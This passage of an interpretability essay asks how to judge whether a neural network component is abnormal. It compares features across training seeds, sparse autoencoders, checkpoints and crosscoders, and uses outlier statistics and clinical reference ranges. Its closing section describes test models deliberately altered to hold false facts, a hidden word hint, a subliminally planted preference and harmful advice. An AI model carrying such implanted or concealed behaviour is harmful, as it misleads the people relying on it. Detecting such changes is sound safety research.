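Unstable heads can still be important. Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and found that, in later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions than their neighbours. The correlations were small and noisy, but they are a reason not to dismiss a head as an accident of one run just because it lacks a close counterpart in other runs.

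The training recipe also affects how many counterparts exist. Heads in the deeper models were considerably more stable when the models were trained with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, instead of Adam, a common procedure for adjusting weights. The models' predictions were about as good with either one. Networks that perform equally well can therefore be fairly uniform or quite varied inside, depending on how they were trained.

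### Two autoencoders on the same network

Superposition is a reason to compare learned features instead of neurons. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports that the measured similarity between small artificial models was typically higher when the comparison used SAE features rather than neurons. Liu and colleagues found the same tendency in trained vision and language models.

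But SAE features also depend on the SAE's own seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared two SAEs trained on the same network, Llama 3 8B, and found that only 30 percent of their features were shared. Each SAE had about 131,000 features. The study paired these one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the weights that detect the two features and between the directions that represent them. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

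The network was identical in both cases, so the other 70 percent reflect a difference between the SAEs. Two bone scanners may give different densities for one patient, but they show the same bones, whereas the two SAEs identified mostly different parts in the same network.

If two SAEs trained on the same network share 30 percent of their features, then a 30 percent overlap between SAEs trained on different networks is no evidence that the networks differ. A researcher would have to train several SAEs on each network to separate differences between the networks from differences between SAE training runs.

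Features without a counterpart aren't always meaningless. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test gave this description a high score. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often foreign ones. Training more SAEs reveals counterparts for some of these features, but slowly. With nine SAEs trained on the smaller Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

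Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in *Position* that suitable SAEs can find consistent features. They report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which use a fixed number of features on each input. They also argue on theoretical grounds that, under ideal conditions, only one set of features can reproduce the activations, apart from differences in order and scale.

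Their figure is an average similarity, not a share of features, so it contradicts the 30 percent less directly than it may seem to. If 65 percent of features had perfect matches and the rest had matches with a similarity of 0.43, the average would be 0.80, but over a third of the features would still lack a counterpart at the 0.7 threshold. The studies also used different models and SAEs. Consistency depends on how engineers build the SAE, but a high average doesn't guarantee a counterpart for the feature someone wants to judge.

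### Stable and unstable features

Comparing only two SAEs shows whether a feature has a counterpart, but not how often it reappears. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates this frequency for each feature using 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 percent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs. About 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent, and the rest fell in between.

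Removing unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are less active. The descriptions of unstable features also tended to be more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for stable features. If this holds generally, a reference class of SAEs trained with other seeds fails mostly for features that contribute little.

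Stability is also a better sign that a feature reflects something the network learned than a plausible description is. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, few features were stable, but some features still received descriptions that scored well on automatic tests.

The share of stable features varies greatly with the SAE's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs at each of several settings on the small model Pythia-70M. When each SAE used 64 features per token, 64 percent of the features had a match in both other SAEs, compared with only 3.4 percent at 256 features per token. Most features in the second case never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16 percent were stable. A feature can therefore gain or lose its counterparts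 when an SAE setting changes, even though the network is the same.

Lim and colleagues also found that they could often predict from a single SAE which features would recur. The best single predictor was crowding, which is how closely a feature's direction resembles those of its nearest neighbours. In a pair of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one was more crowded about 82 percent of the time. Isolated features were therefore less likely to recur, although the researchers had expected the opposite. This differs from the result for neurons, which are more likely to recur if they stand out in their layer. The two studies measure different kinds of unusualness, but together they show that comparing a component with its neighbours cannot generally replace comparing it across seeds.

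In a crowded region, a feature might match a nearby direction that represents something else. To check for such mismatches, the researchers compared when the matched features fired. Their activations had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the next-closest candidates, so the matched features respond to the same text. The study did not test whether they also have the same effect on the model, which must be known to judge their function.

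All these stability figures may be somewhat high, because the SAEs within each of the three experiments were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

### Matching subspaces

Some features may fail to recur because the same thing can have more than one good description. For example, we can describe any position on a map by its distance north and east of a point, or by its distance northeast and northwest. The two pairs of directions differ but cover the same plane. Mathematicians call such a plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions, a subspace.

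Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds nearly always recovered the other 80. They also recovered the plane, but the features they found for it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace from one SAE approximated the unstable features of another well. The evidence is weaker than in the artificial case because the subspace is large. By one measure, the unstable features effectively fill about 60 percent of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 percent of the variation of arbitrary directions. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

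These SAEs were all trained on activations from one network. Each network may use its own coordinates, so comparisons of subspaces across networks have to allow for that. Bali and colleagues compared the activations passed between layers using a measure that ignores rotations, and found them much more similar across seeds than attention heads were. They measured heads in a different and perhaps stricter way, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the result supports the idea that networks can represent the same things while dividing the computation differently among their components.

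If a subspace does recur, we can remove all of it from each network and compare the increases in loss. This could reveal that a network uses some kind of information poorly, but it would not identify a faulty feature within the subspace. The approach also becomes trivial if the subspace is too large. If it included everything the layer represents, we would only be comparing whole layers.

### Matching roles

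We can also start with a job and ask which components do it. Trott suggests induction heads as good candidates. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps predict the token that followed it. For example, once "Marie Curie" has appeared, the head makes "Curie" more likely after the next "Marie". Induction heads appear in models of many sizes, and their job is closely related to the training objective.

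To compare networks, we would give each the same text with repeated phrases and measure how much its induction heads improve its predictions. Measuring the combined contribution of all these heads, preferably by removing them together, would also account for networks that have duplicate heads or split the function across several heads. More importantly, a network whose induction heads had failed would stay in the comparison with a low score. Pairing heads by their attention patterns might exclude that network, because a failed head may no longer resemble its counterparts.

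This works only for jobs that someone has already identified, and no one can say what job most neurons do. It also changes what we are judging, because a low score shows that a network's heads do a job poorly, but the network may do the same job elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to the preceding token, a job usually associated with attention heads. A network with weak previous-token heads might therefore have neurons that make up for them, so we would have to test both before calling the weak heads a defect of the network.

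## How many training runs a reference class needs

To judge a network's induction heads, we need to know how well such heads typically work in other networks and how much they vary. Both estimates depend on the number of networks compared, which is often small: Gurnee and colleagues and Nandan and colleagues each used five. With so few, a common test for outliers can't identify any network as abnormal, however badly its induction heads work.

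### Fifty runs and two outliers

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studies how much language models vary when the same training is repeated with different seeds. It covers ten runs at each of five model sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights). Each run used about 300 billion tokens of English text. The seed determined both the starting weights and how the documents were shuffled into batches.

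To find outliers, the researchers compared each run's final accuracy with the mean of the ten runs of its size, on four tasks where every model did better than chance. They counted a run as an outlier if it was more than two standard deviations from that mean on a task. Only two of the fifty runs qualified, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size. These were also the only runs with sudden spikes in their training loss, and their weights went through an unusual sequence of states during training.

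The runs agreed less on individual answers than on overall accuracy. The researchers compared each run with seed 0 using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ended at about 0.5, which is moderate. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on about 62 percent. Ten runs may therefore be enough to measure overall accuracy well, but not anything that varies more. A single component's contribution probably varies more, since networks can divide the same work differently.

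The classes at the two smallest model sizes may also mix two training recipes. According to Pythia Paths, an unsigned note on the released models, seed 0 at each of these sizes used training text with duplicates removed, while the other nine seeds used the full text. This fits the official collection, EleutherAI's *PolyPythias*, which lists a model trained on deduplicated text beside the nine other seeds at 14 million weights. The possible mix does not affect the outliers at 410 million weights.

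### The largest possible standard score

A run that belongs to its own reference class affects the mean and standard deviation by which we judge it. Suppose a class has n runs, and all of them have the same score except one, which is lower by d. That run pulls the mean down by d/n, so it lies d(n − 1)/n below the mean. It also creates all the variation in the class, and the standard deviation comes out at d/√n. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

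largest standard score = (n − 1)/√n

The size of the failure, d, cancels out. If the other runs differ from one another, the standard deviation is larger and the score closer to zero, so no run can exceed this limit. Shiffler published the result in 1988 and noted that small data sets cannot contain outliers more than four standard deviations from the mean.

| Runs in the class | Largest possible standard score |
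|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 2.85 |
| 18 | 4.01 |
| 50 | 6.93 |

A rule that requires more than two standard deviations can therefore never flag one run out of five. If a component contributes 0.050 in four networks and nothing in the fifth, the mean is 0.040 and the standard deviation is 0.022, so the component's standard score in the fifth network is −1.79. Some software divides by n instead of n − 1 when calculating the standard deviation, which raises the limit for five runs to exactly 2, still too low for the rule to flag.

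This limit can go unnoticed in practice. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, describe data on more than 600,000 disk drives that worked in groups of 14. They gave each drive a standard score within its group for how busy it was, and no score exceeded 3.474. The team that supplied the data attributed this to physical constraints on the drives, but 3.474 is the mathematical limit for a group of 14 (13/√14).

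### Bad runs that hide one another

Two bad runs in the same class make each other harder to detect, because both of them lower the mean and widen the spread. Statisticians call this masking. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) defines it as one outlier hiding the effect of another and traces the discussion back to the 1970s. Chamness and Traylor calculated the limit for k equally bad members of a class of n:

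largest standard score = √((n − 1)(n − k) / (nk))

With one bad run in ten this gives 2.85, as before, but with two it gives only 1.90. If a component contributes 0.050 in eight networks and nothing in the other two, neither bad run is more than two standard deviations below the mean. Making one of them worse also widens the spread, so at most one can be that far below.

By the same formula, the rule needs at least six runs to flag one bad run, 11 to flag two equally bad ones, and 16 to flag three. Adding runs does not help if the same share of them is bad. In a very large class, the limit depends only on that share and falls to 2 when the share reaches one fifth, so the rule never flags a defect that is equally severe in a fifth of all runs.

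Boorse's theory has difficulty with diseases that nearly everyone has, such as tooth decay. A cutoff of two standard deviations creates the same difficulty even when a condition is much less common. Boorse can reply that the cutoff is a convention and choose a smaller one, but a smaller cutoff will also flag more runs that are only slightly below average.

### The scores of seeds 3 and 4

The two outliers in *PolyPythias* both performed badly, so masking should have affected them. If both were below average on a task, the rule could have flagged only one of them on that task. They must therefore have been flagged on different tasks, if the researchers applied the rule as they describe it. Van der Wal and colleagues do not print the scores for each task, but the full evaluation results are public, according to the model card for EleutherAI's *PolyPythias*.

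The paper does list one number for each seed in a table of regression results, including −0.57 for seed 3 and −2.80 for seed 4. It calls them coefficients, but they are most likely the regression's predictions of each run's average standard score on the four tasks. The regression predicts this average from the number of checkpoints the run spent in each of five training states, so it should have a coefficient for each state, not for each seed. The ten numbers also add up to zero, and their variance is 0.96, close to the roughly 0.97 expected for predicted averages given the quality of fit that the paper reports. Because the fit is very close, the predictions should be near the real averages.

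On that reading, seed 3 looks ordinary at −0.57 only because seed 4 is in the class. The other eight runs all lie between 0.29 and 0.49. The following table gives the standard scores of both seeds, recalculated from these numbers for three comparison classes.

| Comparison class | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten runs | −0.6 | −2.7 |
| The other nine runs | −0.6 | −9.3 |
| The eight runs without loss spikes | −14.8 | −48.2 |

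The last row probably exaggerates the change, because predicted scores vary less than real ones. But the direction of the change is clear, and seed 3 goes from unremarkable to extreme even though the network stays the same.

It is still puzzling that the rule flagged only these two runs. If accuracies were normally distributed, it should also have flagged about four of the 160 scores from the smaller models by chance, but it flagged none. The researchers call the rule a simple heuristic and say a formal test would have needed more tasks. The loss spikes and unusual training states are better evidence that something went wrong in these two runs.

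### Leaving the judged run out

Comparing each run only with the others removes the upper limit on the standard score, and seed 4 then stands out with a score of −9.3. It doesn't help with seed 3, because seed 3's comparison class still includes seed 4.

Using few runs also increases the number of false alarms, because they give only a rough estimate of the mean and standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve and we know its true mean and standard deviation, about 2 percent of ordinary runs fall more than two standard deviations below the mean. If we estimate both from nine other runs, the figure rises to about 5 percent, and with four other runs to about 9 percent. An engineer who checked a thousand components against four other runs would get nearly ninety low scores even if nothing was wrong.

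Leaving out both bad runs works much better, but it requires knowing which runs are bad. Excluding them for their low accuracy would be circular, like excluding heavy drinkers because their livers are diseased. Their loss spikes are an easier reason to defend, because the spikes are separate evidence that training went wrong. This still restricts the class to runs that trained smoothly, and whether to do that depends on the purpose of the comparison.

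Some tests can find several outliers without the analyst specifying which values to check. NIST, the American standards institute, describes one that removes the most extreme value, recalculates the mean and standard deviation, and repeats this up to a number of times chosen in advance. The test then compares the largest score at each step with a critical value that depends on how many runs remain. With a limit of three removals and the usual 5 percent level, it identifies only seeds 4 and 3 as outliers among the ten numbers above.

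Another approach is to use statistics that a few extreme values hardly affect. The median is one, and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the class, are another. A method by the statistician John Tukey flags any value more than one and a half times the distance between the quartiles beyond the nearer quartile. For the same ten numbers, the quartiles are 0.29 and 0.47, so the lower boundary is

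0.29 − 1.5 × (0.47 − 0.29) = 0.02

Both bad seeds are below it and the other eight are above it.

These methods also fail once a defect is common enough. Tukey's method can miss a defect shared by a quarter of the runs, because the lower quartile then falls among the bad ones. A method based on the median and typical distances from it can work until about half the runs are bad. So even when everyone agrees on the reference class, the choice of statistic affects how widespread a fault can be before it counts as normal. In a class of ten networks, choosing Boorse's mean or Hausman's median could easily change whether a component counts as normal.

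### Why laboratories ask for 120 people

The number of healthy people a clinical laboratory needs to establish a normal range is most often given as 120. This figure comes from guidance by the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, which writes standards for medical testing. Its *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory* (2010) explains the reasoning.

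A laboratory sets the limits of a normal range at the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of results. The recommended method puts the results in order and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. It needs at least 39 people to distinguish the lowest 2.5 percent from the lowest 5 percent. But with 39 people, the lowest result sets the lower limit, and it may come from an unusual person. With 120 people, the third-lowest result sets the lower limit. A sample of 120 is also the smallest from which the laboratory can calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for each limit using only the order of the results. Each subclass needs its own 120 people after the laboratory has removed any outliers.

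There are reasons for the convention of using 120 people, but some researchers want a different number. *An innovative approach based on real-world big data mining* calls 120 far from enough for substances whose levels vary widely, and CLSI mentions a proposal to use up to 700 when the distribution is very lopsided. *Confidence intervals of reference limits in small reference sample groups* suggests that about 55 can be enough if the results follow a bell curve. Its criterion is that the uncertainty in each limit of the normal range should span less than a fifth of that range.

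Ten runs are far from meeting this criterion. Davis and Hamilton (2021), in *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision*, give an approximate formula for bell-shaped data:

uncertainty in a limit = ± 2.81 × standard deviation / √n

Suppose a component contributes 0.050 on average across ten networks, with a standard deviation of 0.010. The lower limit of normal is then about 0.030, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.022 to 0.039, so we couldn't say whether a component that contributes 0.030 is abnormal. A component that contributes 0.020, like the one we compared with three classes earlier, would still be below the limit. With 120 networks, the plausible range for the limit would shrink to 0.028 to 0.033.

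For classes of 10 to 19 people, Davis and Hamilton advise listing the results in order and calculating only a median or mean. They advise against publishing reference data from ten people or fewer, which would rule out every class in *PolyPythias*.

This standard is too strict for some questions about networks. Laboratories need many people because they want to place a limit precisely in the tail of a distribution, where a patient's result may be only slightly low. A component that does nothing in one network and a great deal in nine others is clearly unusual, wherever the limit lies. Ten runs can therefore reveal a gross failure, though they are too few to show that a component is in the lowest 2.5 percent.

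The laboratories' method also depends on choosing healthy people. Davis and Hamilton show that if three people in a group of 100 have a disease that lowers the result, a sick person's result can become the lower limit of normal, because the third-lowest result sets that limit. Laboratories therefore exclude people with recent illnesses and other relevant conditions in advance. Boorse can't add this exclusion to his definition without making it circular. An engineer who only wants to find faults can exclude bad runs, provided there is some independent sign of which runs went well.

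### Deciding when to split a class

A large class may contain groups that need separate standards. CLSI's guideline gives measurements of a liver enzyme, ALT, in 120 female and 120 male medical students. The upper limit is 54 units per litre for all 240 students, 46 for the women and 55 for the men. A woman with a level of 50 is therefore normal among all the students but abnormal among the women.

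The guideline says that separate ranges for the sexes or for age groups may not be justified unless they are useful in the clinic or have a good basis in physiology. It also discusses several statistical criteria:

- The averages of the two groups differ by at least 25 percent of the width of the combined normal range.
- More than 4 percent of one group falls outside one of the combined limits, where 2.5 percent would be expected.
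- One group's standard deviation is at least one and a half times the other's.

Statistical significance alone is not enough, because any difference becomes significant in a large enough sample. These criteria can disagree, and the guideline does not present any of them as final.

Another common criterion is the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them. *Derivation of Russian-specific reference intervals for complete blood count* considers splitting a class when this ratio reaches 0.4, and *Defining Reference Intervals for Complete Blood Count and Micronutrient Parameters* uses 0.35. A ratio of 0.38 would therefore favour separate ranges in the second study but not the first. The Russian study reports that 0.4 was inferred from the existing practice of giving men and women separate ranges. Such a threshold can extend the practice consistently to new substances, but it can't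 show that the practice was right, just as Boorse's appeal to medical usage can't show that the usage is right.

There are rarely enough training runs of a network to split into separate classes. For example, the previous-token heads of the smallest Pythia models tend to form in one of two layers, depending on the seed. If ten runs divided evenly between the two layers, each class would have five members, too few for a rule of two standard deviations to flag any of them. The 4 percent criterion would also be useless, because one run would be 20 percent of its class.

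Even a criterion designed to adjust for the size of the groups fails here. The guideline describes a test that divides the difference between two averages by its uncertainty and recommends a split if the result exceeds

3 × √(average group size / 120)

With 120 people in each group, the threshold is 3, a value chance alone would rarely produce. The threshold falls to 0.61 with five runs in each group, and two groups drawn from the same population would exceed that more than half the time. So with only ten runs in total, a split has to be justified by knowledge of how the networks work. Boorse's distinction between a separate design and a mere variant is relevant because a variant can stay in the larger class.

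It also helps to know what caused a difference between runs. In most *PolyPythias* runs, the starting weights and the data order change together. EleutherAI's model card lists six further runs at 160 million weights, three that vary only the data order and three that vary only the starting weights. Three runs of each kind are enough to look for large effects, but not to set a separate standard of normality for each source of variation.

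### The cost of another run

Recruiting another healthy volunteer costs a laboratory far less than retraining a large network. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the cost of computing. The computation needed for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights and was trained on the same amount of text, so training it once takes about as much computation as 29 runs at 410 million. A class of 120 such models would take as much as about 3,500 of the smaller runs.

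Some researchers have trained larger models more than once. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten versions of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, each trained on 210 billion tokens, but the checkpoints are not public. Training many sparse autoencoders on one network takes much less compute, but it still gives us only one network.

Stopping bad runs early would save money, but they are hard to identify in time. The researchers could predict final accuracy from the sequence of training states only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when most of the money had been spent.

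Anyone who studies a large model is therefore likely to have only one run of its training recipe, which isn't enough to calculate a standard deviation. When there are too few people for a reference class, Davis and Hamilton suggest comparing patients with their own earlier results. Engineers can often likewise compare a network with its own earlier checkpoints.

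## Earlier checkpoints and models fine-tuned from the same parent

Each PolyPythias run has 154 checkpoints, which can show how a component changed during training. Judging whether the change is normal for that stage of training requires comparison with other runs at the same step. For a fine-tuned network, other models fine-tuned from the same parent are another possible reference class.

These comparisons can disagree about a single component. Suppose that removing an attention head raises the loss by 0.030 at step 50,000 but by only 0.010 at the end of training. The head contributes less than it used to, but if its counterparts in nine other runs declined by the same amount, it is normal for that stage of training. Now suppose that the finished network is fine-tuned into six assistants, and the head's contribution recovers to about 0.025 in five of them but stays at 0.010 in the sixth.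 The head in the sixth assistant is unusual compared with the other five, even though its contribution has not changed since fine-tuning began.

A parent is also an earlier checkpoint of every model fine-tuned from it, so comparing an assistant with its parent is another way to compare a network with an earlier version of itself.

### Counterparts by position

A neuron's position is usually enough to identify its counterpart in another checkpoint of the same run, while finding its counterpart in a network trained from another seed requires a search. Neuron 12 of a layer at step 100,000 has the weights that neuron 12 had at step 99,000, slightly adjusted. Fine-tuning also starts from the parent's weights, so models fine-tuned from the same parent inherit the same order of neurons.

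*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this order survives. For two models with the same architecture, the researchers paired the neurons of each layer one to one across the two models, making the partners as similar as possible. They then checked whether partners tended to be in the same position. If the models had started from unrelated random weights, any agreement in position would be a coincidence, and the researchers could calculate how improbable it was.

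The researchers applied the test to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. It identified all 69 pairs in which one model descended from the other or both had a common ancestor. One of these models was Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's own training, over a third more. The researchers also trained two models of another family on the same data from different seeds, and these showed no such alignment at any of four checkpoints.

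This test gives strong evidence that models are related, but weaker evidence about any one neuron. It combines 32 layers with thousands of neurons in each, so even a correlation of 0.1 between the positions of matched neurons would be overwhelming evidence of a common origin. Many neurons could have changed function without affecting the result. Before relying on a particular neuron's position, we should check that its activations still resemble those of the neuron in the same position in the other model.

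Matching neurons by position fails completely if someone reorders them after fine-tuning, and it also fails after some kinds of pruning. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which reduced each layer from 14,336 neurons to 8,192. Zhu and colleagues matched the activations of the two models and found that the surviving neurons seemed to come from all parts of the original layer. If the survivors were evenly spaced and kept their order, neuron 5,000 in the small model would descend from about neuron 8,750 in the large one. Matching by position also fails when a model learns to imitate another's outputs from its own random starting weights, however similar their behaviour becomes.

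### Small models that get worse with age

The *PolyPythias* runs show why it matters how long a network has trained. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy improved most after about step 1,000. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, it fell at every model size except the largest, 410 million weights, and the fall was clearest in the smallest models. They attribute this to saturation, in which a small model's performance suffers late in training because the list of numbers representing each token is too short for the variety of predictions the output layer has to express.

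One heading in the paper's closing discussion is harder to reconcile with this. It places most improvements between steps 10,000 and 100,000, but the text below it places most of the learning between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which fits the detailed results better.

A small model can be normal among finished models but worse than its own earlier checkpoint. Suppose one of the smallest models answers 38 percent of questions correctly at step 10,000 and 35 percent at the end of training. If the other nine runs average the same scores at those steps, with a standard deviation of 1 point each time, the finished model's standard score is 0 against the other finished models and −3 against their step-10,000 checkpoints. Similarly, a 75-year-old woman can have normal bone density for her age and still have osteoporosis by the T-score, which compares her with young adults.

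Boorse's usual definition counts the late model as normal, while his possible revision, which takes young adults as the standard, would count it as defective. Engineers have a practical reason to prefer the revised standard, because they can go back to the checkpoint from step 10,000, whereas doctors can't restore the bones a patient had at thirty. Comparing only finished models would give engineers no reason to go back, because all of those models declined.

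These accuracies are for whole networks, which can get worse without every component getting worse. If saturation explains the decline, the limit is in how the last layer's outputs are converted into predictions, and a head in an early layer might still work as well as before.

### Training steps and stages of development

Comparing runs at the same step assumes that they develop at the same speed. Children of the same age develop at different speeds, so doctors who assess a child's bones may adjust for skeletal maturity. Van der Wal and colleagues used summary statistics of the weights to sort checkpoints into five training states, which are a rough equivalent of skeletal maturity.

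The runs with 160 million weights all left the first state at about step 2,000, so the step number is a good measure of a network's stage at that size. The runs with 410 million weights left it at about step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps, even after the researchers excluded the two runs with loss spikes. A reference class of these larger runs at step 18,000 would mix networks at different stages.

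We could instead compare networks in the same state, but then we couldn't detect that a network had developed too early or too late. The two runs with loss spikes entered the third state too early and never made the usual move to the fourth. They departed from the usual sequence long before their accuracy fell. Comparing them with other runs at the same step could have revealed the problem early, but they might have looked ordinary among other networks in the third state.

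Agreement between seeds on individual answers peaked early in training, at a kappa of about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The researchers suspect that the seeds agreed early on because all the models began with the same wrong default answers. But agreement between a run's current answers and its own final answers continued to rise until the end of training. In the later part of training, then, each network was settling into its own set of answers without becoming more like the others.

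### Universal neurons at later checkpoints

Nandan and colleagues also checked which individual neurons were universal after 25, 50 and 75 percent of training. More than 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. The figure was above 90 percent in the last two layers and lower in layers 3 to 5. If universality at the two checkpoints were independent, only about 6 percent would have remained universal.

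Most universal neurons therefore keep their counterparts, particularly in the late layers. A neuron that loses them has not necessarily gone wrong. Its excess correlation may have slipped only from 0.51 to 0.49, which puts it below the threshold with hardly any change in its behaviour.

Some neurons also become universal late in training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7 percent at the first checkpoint to 5.6 percent at the second. If 80 percent of those universal at the first checkpoint remained so, about a third of the universal neurons at the second were newly universal.

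The study compared each neuron with neurons in other models at the same step, not with its own earlier activations. So in principle, a neuron and its counterparts could all have changed function together and still have counted as universal. The earliest checkpoint also came a quarter of the way through training, too late to show how the neurons first acquired their functions.

### How a crosscoder matches features

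Learned features have no fixed position, and separate SAEs find largely different features even in one network. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary of features for two or more networks at once. It reads the activations of a parent and a descendant on the same text and gives each feature a single strength, f, for both. Each feature also has one direction in the parent, p, and another in the descendant, d. Leaving out constants, the crosscoder approximates the activations as follows:

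parent's activations ≈ f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …

descendant's activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Directions p₁ and d₁ are counterparts by construction, because they share the strength f₁. Their lengths show how much the feature adds to each model's activations, and a common measure of exclusivity compares them:

descendant's share = length of d / (length of p + length of d)

A feature that is equally strong in both models has a share of 0.5. If its length is 0.1 in the parent and 0.9 in the descendant, the share is 0.9. If p, its length in the parent, is zero, the share is 1 and the feature counts as exclusive to the descendant.

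The same method works for a series of checkpoints. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia models. Most features began to form around step 1,000, and simple ones tended to form first. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction features, which help continue repeated phrases, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A network without induction features is therefore normal at step 5,000 but would be abnormal at the end of training, much as being unable to reproduce is normal for an infant but not for an adult.

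Most features lasted for over 60 percent of the checkpoints. This is a larger share than it seems, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints came before step 1,000, so a feature that appeared at that step and lasted to the end would be present in only 66 percent of them.

The features' directions changed abruptly by almost 90 degrees around step 1,000, then rotated slowly. Someone who looked for a feature at step 500 using its direction from the finished network would probably miss it, even if the feature was already there.

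### Features that replace one another

A component may contribute less than it used to because another has taken over its function. Ge and colleagues examined how a small Pythia model predicts the right verb form in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Different features contributed most at different points in training. Two of them marked the end of the phrase between subject and verb, one more accurately than the other. If a more accurate feature replaces a cruder one, the cruder one's decline is not a fault. Before we call a component worse than it was at an earlier checkpoint, we should check whether the network still performs the task.

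This turnover continues after performance has levelled off. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied three models with about a billion weights each. The Pythia model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to over 90 percent within the first 4 billion training tokens, then stayed stable. But by 286 billion tokens, some of the features that had been important at 4 billion no longer were, and new ones had become important. Early features often detected particular word fragments, while later ones detected broader categories such as prepositions.

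To track these changes, Bayazit and colleagues divided the size of a feature's effect at one checkpoint by the sum of its effects at all the checkpoints they compared. They ignored whether each effect helped or harmed the model. A feature that helped early and harmed equally later would therefore look stable, though it would have lost its function by Boorse's standard.

### Exclusive features that come from the training objective

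Some features look exclusive to one model only because of how the crosscoder learns. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the chat version that Google fine-tuned from it. They counted a feature as exclusive to the chat model if its direction in the base model was at most a fifth as long as in the chat model.

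The original kind of crosscoder is trained with a penalty for each active feature, equal to the feature's strength times the combined length of its two directions. This penalty helps keep the number of active features low, but it can produce false exclusives in two ways.

One is shrinkage. In a simplified case with a feature strength of 1, suppose that a feature really contributes 1.0 to the chat model and 0.3 to the base model. The crosscoder chooses each length to minimize

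(true contribution − length)² + 0.6 × length

The best length is the true contribution minus 0.3, which is 0.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The feature therefore looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at almost a third of the chat model's strength.

The other is decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one concept with different features in the two models. A shared feature of length 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty per unit of strength. Two separate features, each of length 1 in one model and 0 in the other, add the same amount when they fire together, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

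To detect both problems, they took each feature's direction in the chat model and measured how much it helped to reconstruct the base model's activations. A feature that is new to the chat model should hardly help. By this test, most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features were not specific to the chat model.

A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem by dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest features across a batch of text. The researchers tested this by adding features to the base model's activations and running the modified activations through the rest of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the more exclusive half of the top features closed 50 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions at the start of a reply, while the less exclusive half closed 6 percent. With the original penalty, the more exclusive half did no better than the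 less exclusive half.

The remaining chat-only features make sense for an assistant. Some respond to harmful requests that the model should refuse, and others respond to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings. About 40 percent fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies, so a test on ordinary web text would miss much of what these features do.

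Bayazit and colleagues used the older kind of penalty, so some of the features they describe as appearing or vanishing may be artefacts. Measuring a feature's effect on the model's answers does not remove this risk, because if the penalty shrinks the feature's direction to zero at one checkpoint, its measured effect there will also be zero.

### Ten deliberately altered models

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject may change only a few features, and these contribute so little to the activations that an ordinary crosscoder uses its limited number of active features on what the two models share. *Delta-Crosscoder*, by Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), addresses this problem by reserving 80 percent of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models. It also adds a loss term that trains these features to predict the difference between the two models' activations.

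The researchers tested it on ten models with known alterations. Two had learned false facts, such as that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for a cake. One had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and another had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The other six gave harmful answers after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

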